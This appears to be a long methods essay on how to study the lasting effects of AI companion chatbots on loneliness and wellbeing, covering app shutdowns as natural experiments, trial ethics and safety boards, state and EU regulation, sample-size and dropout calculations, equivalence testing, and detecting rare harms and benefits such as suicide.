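A natural experiment occurs when an outside event changes some people's access to an AI companion for reasons unrelated to how they were doing. Companion companies often create such events. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 between February 2023 and May 2026, including Replika's removal of erotic roleplay and 11 complete withdrawals. In 20 of the 30, users had no adequate warning.

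For 19 of these events, the researchers used automated classifiers to estimate how many Reddit posts expressed distress each day. They then fitted an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and looks for a break:

expected distress = usual level + trend × day + adjustment for other forums + jump at the event + change in trend × days since the event

The other forums, including one about films and one about mental health, helped account for news or seasons that affected everyone. After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%. If 10% of posts had expressed anxiety before the event, 10.9% would do so afterwards. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but the interval around that figure included zero.

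Loneliness initially rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations. Both this extra loneliness and the average rise in stress then declined. If the trends had continued, the first would have disappeared in about ten days and the second in about fifteen. A study of only the first week could therefore find harm that had faded by the third, although measured distress may also have fallen because upset users stopped posting.

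The method tracks forums rather than individual users, so its results can shift when different people post. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a day, 100 of them anxious. If bad news attracts 50 more posts from occasional visitors, 15 of them anxious, the odds that a post is anxious rise by 11% even if no regular user becomes more anxious. Do and colleagues also usually included an event only if it had drawn a documented negative reaction, so their averages probably exaggerate the effect of a typical change.

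Some events allow a better comparison. In March 2023, Replika restored erotic roleplay for people who had signed up before 1 February, so researchers with access to its records could compare users who joined just before that date with those who joined just after.

In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, creating another cutoff, this one at age 18. But a user who was a month short of 18 lost access for only a month. To study a loss of two years, researchers would have to compare 16-year-olds with 18-year-olds, who differ in many other ways. Some under-18s also got around the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how easily young people could sign up with a false age. If the ban stopped only 60% of under-18 users, researchers would have to divide the difference in outcomes between the age groups by 0.60, as in an encouragement trial.

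Banning open-ended chat may have done both good and harm. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that some users objected to the restrictions because teenagers relied on companion apps for comfort and creativity, which were taken away along with the sexual content.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and a buyer has since bid more than $32 million for the platform. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s do not transfer. If the court approves the sale, it should close around 31 December. So far the sale means only a change of owner for adults, but it could be a second loss for teenagers. To study that loss, researchers would need to survey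 the teenagers before their accounts go.

### Losing a companion and never having had one

Even a perfect study of a shutdown would estimate the effect of losing a companion, which includes grief that someone who never had one wouldn't feel. Smokers often feel worse for weeks after quitting, but that doesn't show that cigarettes were good for them. Likewise, distress after a shutdown doesn't show that the companion had been helping or harming the user.

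How a relationship ends also matters. Do and colleagues cite a study by Banks of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed with about a week's notice. Many described the loss as a death and tried to rebuild their companion on another platform. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found more closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves, while those who believed a change was reversible kept trying to fix it. People who choose to leave may have been less attached to begin with, so the choice may not explain all of the difference in closure.

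Following people for a year or more would help distinguish lasting effects from temporary ones, since grief usually eases while a lost friendship or a gain in confidence can remain. The comparison group should still include people who never had an AI companion.

### Products that change faster than trials finish

If a two-year trial starts now, the product it tests may no longer exist when the results are published. This is a serious objection to testing a single named app, and it already applies to Li and colleagues' two-week trial.

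Future companions will probably still vary in warmth, memory and how often they prompt people to return, so a trial of those features could remain useful after the tested model is retired. Such a trial is more useful if researchers measure the feature on a common scale, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth.

The reply is only partly convincing, because a feature's effect may depend on the rest of the product. Short summaries of earlier chats made no detectable difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but a companion that remembers two years of conversations in detail could have quite different effects. Researchers could repeat the first month of an old trial with each new model. If the early results were similar, the older long-run findings would be more likely to apply to that model, although its later results could still differ.

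Alternatively, researchers could let the product change during the trial. They would then estimate the effect of two years of using whatever versions the company released, as real users do.

### Ethics

Researchers may assign lonely people to an AI companion only if experts are uncertain whether it will help or harm them, and if participants understand that uncertainty. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial had ethics approval, informed consent and continuous monitoring. In a two-year trial, researchers should also ask for consent again as people become more attached and as new evidence arrives.

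Participants must be free to stop at any time without losing money they have already earned. The people who quit the chatbot may be those it harmed, so researchers should ask whether they may keep sending them surveys. Researchers also need a plan for the end of the trial, since Kirk and colleagues' participants were saddest in the final week. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss. Researchers running a long trial could give participants notice and let them save their conversations and keep the companion.

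An independent board should review results as they arrive and stop the trial if one group is clearly suffering. The board of CAST, a trial of heart drugs, did this when patients on two of the drugs began dying at a higher rate. A board should be much slower to stop a companion trial for success, since a fall in loneliness at one month may not last.

Safeguards also change what the trial measures. If staff call every participant who reports suicidal thoughts, the trial will probably show less harm than the same product causes among people who get no such call. Excluding people at high risk protects them, but it means the trial can't show how the product affects them. These are reasons to interpret reassuring results cautiously, but they don't justify dropping the safeguards.

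Deactivation studies need similar care, because some users say a companion keeps them from harming themselves. Paying them $25 a week to stop could be more dangerous than asking a newcomer to start.

Children can't consent for themselves, and it would be hard to justify assigning a ten-year-old to use an AI companion for years. Researchers could instead study children who already use one and randomly assign some of them a measure likely to protect them, such as a nightly cutoff or advice for their parents. They would learn whether the measure works, but not how growing up with a companion compares with growing up without one.

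### Monitoring after release

Regulators don't wait for long trials to tell them everything about a drug. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects after it goes on sale, and analysts look for problems that come up unusually often. One common measure is

reporting ratio = share of this product's reports that mention a problem ÷ share of other products' reports that mention it

If 50 of 500 reports about one companion mention lost sleep, compared with 100 of 5,000 reports about other companions, the ratio is 5 (0.10 ÷ 0.02). This ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove harm, because a newspaper story about insomnia could have prompted the extra reports. Analysts would then look for a difference in usage or health records between the companion's users and a suitable comparison group.

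Incident reports work best for sudden, unusual events. People are unlikely to file one about a gradual change, such as a friendship cooling over two years. To detect slow changes, a company or regulator would need to survey a random sample of users every few months, keep surveying those who stop using the product, and compare the whole sample with similar people who never used it.

### What the law requires

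American rules come mainly from the states. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, with nine more states to follow in 2027. The common themes are telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and not posing as a licensed professional, but they do not include evidence about long-term effects.

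States have added further protections for children since then:

- California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September, makes operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. The bills signed that day also limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).
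- New York's new law bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors from 1 January 2027, including chatbots that pretend to be human. Providers must delete age data after checking it, as LaCasse (2026) reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. That protects privacy but could make it harder to study young users later.

Because the state laws start on different dates, researchers could compare young people in states where the laws are in effect with those in states where they aren't yet. The comparison would fail if companies applied the strictest rules everywhere.

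California comes closest to requiring data. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and to describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The report can't include anything else, so readers won't learn how many users the operator has.

Counts like these can mislead. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users in crisis. One detects 90% of them and makes 900 referrals, while the other detects 10% and makes 100. The company with better detection will look nine times as dangerous. The law requires "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts but, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, doesn't define them.

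The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, and it requires providers to make clear that a chatbot is AI unless this is obvious. Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release, but a chatbot is not high-risk just because it offers companionship. The UK's Online Safety Act was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but those duties don't address slow effects such as lost friendships.

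An app can count as a medical device in the US, the EU and the UK if its maker claims it treats depression, and it may then need clinical evidence and monitoring after release. A company can often avoid these requirements by marketing the same conversations as companionship instead of treatment.

### What companies would have to share

Researchers could do much of this work without reading anyone's conversations. They would need companies to provide:

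- the number of active users each month, by age band, so that counts of harm become rates;
- the date and nature of every change to the model, its memory and its prompts to return;
- the times and lengths of chats, for users who agree to link them to surveys;
- the results of all long-run experiments, including comparisons with older versions;
- advance notice of shutdowns, so that researchers can survey users beforehand.

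Chat logs need much stronger protection. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported for Futurism that 42 state attorneys general objected when Character.AI's user data came up for sale. Researchers who need the text could analyse it on a secure system and export only totals.

In the Facebook experiments, Meta recruited the users and switched off their accounts, but unpaid independent academics had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the wording of the paper. Meta could not block publication. A company could accept the same terms for a companion trial now, but a regulator would probably have to impose them on a company that expected unfavorable results.

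## How long to follow people and how many to enrol

A well-designed trial can still miss a lasting effect if it ends too early or includes too few people. Its length should depend on the process under study. Novelty wears off in weeks, friendships form over months, and gains can take a year or two to fade. Any effect that remains after a year or two is likely to be small, so a long trial usually needs more people than a short one.

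### Matching the follow-up to the process

In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, the extra appeal of warm chatbots was still shrinking at the twentieth session, and it would have disappeared by the seventh week if the fitted trends had continued. A measurement at three months should therefore come after most of the novelty has worn off, at least for people who chat on most days.

Friendships take longer to form. The University of Kansas' *How to make friends?* (2018) describes how Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher there, asked 355 adults about someone they had met since a recent move and followed 112 first-year students through their first weeks at university. He estimated that people need 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends, 80 to 100 to become friends and more than 200 to become good friends. Florida Tech's *331 Time & Close Friendship* reports that pairs who remained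 acquaintances rarely spent more than 30 hours together in nine weeks.

Suppose a woman who has just moved to town spends three hours a week with a new acquaintance, then starts spending one of those hours with a chatbot instead.

| Stage | At three hours a week | At two hours a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casual friend (50 hours) | 17 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Friend (90 hours) | 30 weeks | 45 weeks |
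| Good friend (200 hours) | 67 weeks | 100 weeks |

After a month, she and the acquaintance have spent about 13 hours together if she doesn't use the chatbot, or 9 if she does, so they are still acquaintances either way. A one-month trial could detect that they spend an hour less together each week, but not that this delays their friendship. Detecting the delay would take six months to a year or more.

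Hall's hours are a rough guide. People spend more time with those they already like, so losing an hour may delay a friendship by less than the table implies. Some people also form friendships much faster. Hall found first-year students who spent a third of their waking hours in a month, or roughly 160 hours, with one good friend. His estimates don't cover how long an old friendship takes to lapse.

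To detect fadeout, researchers need to test people again one to two years after they stop using a companion, because most of the cognitive gains in education trials had disappeared by then. Watts and colleagues compared effects only where researchers had used the same measure each time, and a companion trial should also keep its measures the same. Children need longer follow-up, because gains like those from the Norwegian language programme can last for months before they disappear. A trial of an AI toy for four-year-olds should therefore follow them well into primary school. Using school records would make the later years of follow-up cheaper.

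### A schedule for adults

The schedule below is for a trial in which one group gets an AI companion and the other does not. After a year, the researchers ask a randomly chosen half of the companion group to stop using it, with notice and their agreement. The rest can continue.

| When | Why |
| --- | --- |
| Twice before the start, a week apart | People often report more distress the first time they answer, so the second set of answers is a better starting point |
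| 1 month | Allows comparison with existing trials |
| 3 months | Most of the novelty should have worn off |
| 6 months | Habits have settled, and new friendships may have begun to differ |
| 12 months | Closer friendships have had time to form, and the season is the same as at the start |
| 13 months | Shows early grief or relief among those who have just stopped |
| 18 and 24 months | Show what remains six and twelve months after stopping, and what a second year does to those who continue |

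Splitting the companion group lets researchers study continued use and stopping separately, but it makes the later comparisons less precise. To compare half of that group with the whole control group as precisely as they could have compared all of it, they would need to enrol about 50% more people in each group from the start.

All participants should answer at the same intervals. In *Living with AI Companions*, the gap between the two surveys averaged 362 days (SD 88), so perhaps a third of participants answered the second survey less than nine months or more than fifteen months after the first. This variation makes it harder to measure any effect that changes over the year.

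### The basic sample size

For a trial with two equal groups, the usual formula is

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the true effect in SD. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is the usual cutoff for significance, and the 0.84 is the extra distance needed for 80% of trials to reach it. This is called 80% power, and it means that one trial in five would still miss a real effect.

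A study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. If a companion reduced loneliness by 0.20 SD and the benefit faded at the same rate as gains in cognitive skills, 0.09 SD would remain after six to twelve months and 0.036 SD after one to two years.

| True effect | People per group | With a baseline measurement | Number to enrol if 30% drop out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
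| 0.20 SD | 390 | 250 | 360 |
| 0.09 SD | 1,940 | 1,240 | 1,770 |
| 0.036 SD | 12,100 | 7,750 | 11,100 |

Measuring loneliness at the start reduces the number of people a study needs, because much of the variation in final loneliness was already there. If initial and final scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the initial score multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². The table assumes a correlation of 0.6, so the required sample is 64% of the size it would be without the adjustment.

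Adjusting for initial scores reduces the required sample more in short studies than in two-year ones, because people's lives change less and their initial scores better predict their final ones. In the first version of Fang and colleagues' paper, a person who started one point lonelier than another was predicted to be 0.88 points lonelier after four weeks. If scores were about as spread out at the end as at the start, the correlation between initial and final scores was also close to 0.88, and adjusting for initial loneliness would cut the required sample by more than three-quarters.

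Measuring people repeatedly also makes the estimate more precise. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness at the start of their trial and four more times during it. Their result implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD, whereas a simple comparison of two groups that size would give 0.08. Without the extra measurements and statistical adjustments, they would have needed about three times as many people for the same precision.

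A long companion trial could reasonably aim to detect an effect of 0.10 SD, about the size Zhao and colleagues found. With the same correlation and dropout as in the table, that takes about 1,430 people per group, or roughly 3,000 in all. An encouragement trial would need many times more.

### When dropout differs between groups

Enrolling more people makes up for lost precision but does not reduce bias. In the invented trial below, each group starts with 1,000 people. By the end, some would score 80 out of 100 for loneliness and the rest would score 40.

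| | Control group | Harmless chatbot | Harmful chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who would score 80 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| People who would score 40 | 800 | 800 | 700 |
| True average | 48 | 48 | 52 |
| Lonely people who stop answering | 0 | 100 | 125 |
| Average among those who answer | 48 | 44.4 | 48 |

The harmless chatbot seems to reduce loneliness by 3.6 points only because half of the lonely people in that group dropped out of the study. The harmful chatbot made 100 people much lonelier but seems to have no effect, because many of the loneliest dropped out.

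Researchers can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest effects that fit the data they have. The most cautious method gives every missing person the best possible score and then the worst. For the harmful chatbot, 125 missing people could all score 0 or all score 100, so the group's true average lies between 42 and 54.5. The chatbot could therefore make people anywhere from 6 points less lonely to 6.5 points lonelier on average. That range includes the true harm of 4 points, but it is too wide to be much use.

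Another method, trimming, gives narrower bounds by making an extra assumption. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The assumption is that everyone who would have finished in the one-day group would also have finished in the two-week group. If so, about 36 of the 263 people who finished in the two-week group would have dropped out of the one-day group. Nobody knows which 36, so the researchers remove the loneliest 36, then put them back and remove the least lonely 36.

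If scores follow a bell curve, each removal moves the average by about 0.25 SD. The estimated effect was a reduction of 0.10 SD, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of 0.35 SD to an increase of 0.15 SD. If adjusting for initial loneliness halved the spread of scores, the range would narrow to between a reduction of about 0.23 SD and an increase of about 0.03 SD. Neither range includes chance error. Zhao and colleagues' correction for dropout gave a similar estimate, so the original result may well be right.

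The direction in which dropout will bias a study is hard to predict. In *Living with AI Companions*, heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. In Hwang and colleagues' later surveys, by contrast, sceptical and disengaged people were under-represented, which the researchers warn could exaggerate the effects of attachment.

Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. The researchers could not contact about 60% of the original Character.AI sample because those people had become inactive on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. About 92% of the roughly 480 people they could still reach answered, so most of the loss came from relying on one website for contact. A long trial should recruit in a way that allows it to collect several contact details from each person, with permission. It should also pay people for answering surveys, whether or not they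 still use the chatbot.

Researchers should also count dropout the same way in every group. Ibrahim and colleagues report 15.7% attrition in the AI groups and 10% in the control group, which had no AI, in their three-week experiment with 1,400 people. But people in the AI groups counted as finishing only if they completed all twelve sessions, while the control group had to complete only two surveys, so the figures don't show how many final answers were missing from each group.

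### Why "no significant effect" does not mean safe

A small enough trial will usually find no significant harm, however harmful the product. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends that researchers who want to show an effect is negligible first decide how small it would have to be. They can then use an equivalence test, which *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) sets out in symbols. The starting assumption is

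|θ| ≥ δ

where θ is the true effect and δ is the smallest effect that matters. An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no effect. An equivalence test starts by assuming that there is one large enough to matter, and researchers can reject that assumption only with good evidence. In practice, they calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that all of it lies between −δ and δ. For a safety claim, only the harmful end has to pass.

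Suppose researchers decide in advance that the smallest harm that matters is 0.10 SD, which is three points on a 100-point loneliness scale with an SD of 30. Suppose also that three trials of different sizes all find that chatbot users are 0.03 SD lonelier than the control group.

| People per group | 90% interval for added loneliness | Ordinary test | Can it rule out a harm of 0.10 SD? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
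| 150 | −0.16 to 0.22 SD | Not significant | No |
| 1,500 | −0.03 to 0.09 SD | Not significant | Yes |
| 20,000 | 0.01 to 0.05 SD | Significant | Yes |

The two smaller trials would both report "no statistically significant effect", but only the one with 1,500 people per group is reassuring. The largest trial would report a statistically significant harm, but one too small to matter by the standard the researchers chose.

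Guingrich and Graziano's trial is similar to the smallest one in the table. Its 90% interval extends about 0.26 SD either side of the estimate, so it could not have ruled out a harm of 0.20 SD even if both groups had finished equally lonely. Kirk and colleagues compared warm and cold chatbots and found an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 for emotional health. This easily passes a test with a margin of 0.10, but only for the effect of warmth.

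Choosing δ is a value judgement, and a company might prefer a larger δ. Researchers should therefore register their choice before they see any results, and explain it in terms users would understand.

Researchers should also plan how often to check the data. If a safety board applied an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points, it would have about a 14% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless product. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes methods that allow for repeated checks, including some that stay valid however often the board looks. A board may still choose to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is a death.

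### Rare harms

Averages are a poor way to look for events such as suicide attempts, which affect few people. Suppose nobody had such an event in a trial of 981 people, the same size as Fang and colleagues' trial. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)⁹⁸¹. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the trial can't rule out a risk of up to about 3 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of people gives roughly the same limit.

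A risk of that size would affect many people in a widely used product. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, and 0.3% of 800 million is 2.4 million people.

Comparing two groups takes far more people. To detect a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 with 80% power, researchers need

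7.85 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500 per group

Even then, researchers would expect only about 24 events in one group and 47 in the other. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 each year, following people for two years instead of one would roughly halve the number of people needed. Enrolling people with a risk of 1 in 100 would reduce that number to about 2,300 per group, but researchers have the most reason to protect those people.

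Companies can observe far more people than any trial can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many of its users show signs of trouble in a given week:

- about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania;
- about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent;
- about 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

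With 800 million weekly users, these come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people are in more than one category, so the figures can't be added together.

The figures show that many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, which is a good reason to make its responses safer. Someone may open it because they already feel suicidal, and the conversation may help, harm or do neither. The figures can't establish that ChatGPT caused the distress, because OpenAI has no comparison group of similar people who don't use a chatbot, and a weekly count doesn't show how people were doing before they started using ChatGPT.

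The counts are uncertain. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones. Suppose 0.10% of users have suicidal plans, and the detector catches nine in ten of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and two in five of those flags would be false alarms.

A weekly figure is also a poor guide to long-term use. If the same people showed heightened attachment every week, 0.15% of users would be affected over a year. If different people did so each week, the total could reach nearly 8% (52 × 0.15%). The first case would be lasting dependence in a few people, and the second would be brief attachment in many. OpenAI could distinguish them by reporting how many users it flags repeatedly.

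OpenAI could also randomly assign users a feature such as memory or a warmer manner to test whether it increases signs of crisis. Detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% would take about 290,000 people per group. A university could not recruit that many, but each group would be less than 0.04% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A rise might mean only that people felt more able to talk about suicidal thoughts, so the company would also need to compare health outcomes. OpenAI reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, but this measures the chatbot's replies, not what happened to users afterwards.

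### Rare benefits

A trial of ordinary size would also miss the few deaths that companions might prevent. The best-known evidence that they might is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

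Since the survey had no question about suicide, other people may have had the same experience and not mentioned it. But someone who survives a crisis may credit whatever they were using at the time. The paper also describes the same thirty answers both as halted suicidal thoughts and as prevented attempts, which are different outcomes. People who had given up on Replika within a month were not eligible. Maples and colleagues caution that selection bias means their positive findings need further study.

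It is also unclear which part of the product helped. In late 2021, when the survey took place, Replika combined generated replies with scripts by clinical psychologists, and it referred users who mentioned suicidal thoughts to crisis lines. A newer companion without those features might not have the same benefit.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, discusses these reports alongside a test in which none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. Both findings could be true, since a chatbot may keep someone company through a bad night and still respond badly to an explicit statement of suicidal intent.

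Rare benefits are even harder to detect than rare harms. To detect a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, researchers need about 47,000 people per group, twice as many as they need to detect a doubling, because there are fewer events to count. A regulator that monitors only harms could therefore remove a product that was saving lives. Relying on a survey of grateful users could also lead a regulator to leave a product that was causing deaths on the market.

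### When gains and losses cancel out

An average effect of zero could mean that a companion does nothing. It could also mean that 20% of users become 0.5 SD less lonely, 20% become 0.5 SD lonelier and the rest don't change. An equivalence test on the average would pass the companion in both cases.

Researchers can look for signs of both gains and losses in how widely scores vary. If the gains and losses are unrelated to how lonely people would otherwise have been, scores in the chatbot group will be about 5% more spread out than in the control group. Detecting that difference would take about 3,500 people per group and wouldn't show who had been harmed.

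Researchers cannot tell whom an AI companion made lonelier just by looking at who became lonelier during the trial, because some of those people would have become lonelier anyway. For something that changes quickly, such as mood, they could switch the same person's access to the companion on and off several times. That would not work for friendships, which take months to change.

For slow outcomes, researchers have to compare subgroups, such as people who live alone and people who don't. The number needed to detect a difference between the effects in two subgroups is

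people per group = 15.7 ÷ (D² × s × (1 − s))

where D is the difference between the two effects and s is the share of people in one of the subgroups. If half the participants live alone, detecting a difference of 0.20 SD takes about 1,570 people per group, four times as many as detecting an average effect of the same size. If only a tenth live alone, it takes about 4,360. Opposite effects are easier to find. If a companion makes one half of participants 0.20 SD less lonely and the other half 0.20 SD lonelier, the difference is 0.40 SD and 390 per group would be enough, provided the researchers already know which trait divides them.

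Researchers usually don't know which subgroup to test, so they test several. If they run ten unrelated tests and no real differences exist, there is a 40% chance that at least one result will be significant. A strict correction for ten tests prevents most of these false alarms but requires about 70% more people.

Subgroup claims need a control group too. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people with stronger attachment tendencies were lonelier at the end of four weeks, after adjusting for initial loneliness. But they might have become lonelier even without a chatbot. The loneliest participants also tended to move towards the average. On the fitted line, someone who started a point above the average of 2.22 would finish about 0.12 points closer to it. Without a control group, this shift could make chatbots seem to help the loneliest people most.

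In Maples and colleagues' survey, about 23% of students outside the group of thirty said that Replika had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% said it had displaced them, and 69% reported neither. These are users' own judgements, but they give some idea of how much effects vary and suggest that researchers should plan for effects in both directions. A trial could name two or three subgroups in advance, such as people who live alone and people who already use a companion daily, and treat any other differences as ideas to test later. Few trials will have 4,000 people per group, so teams should record these traits in the same way and combine their data.
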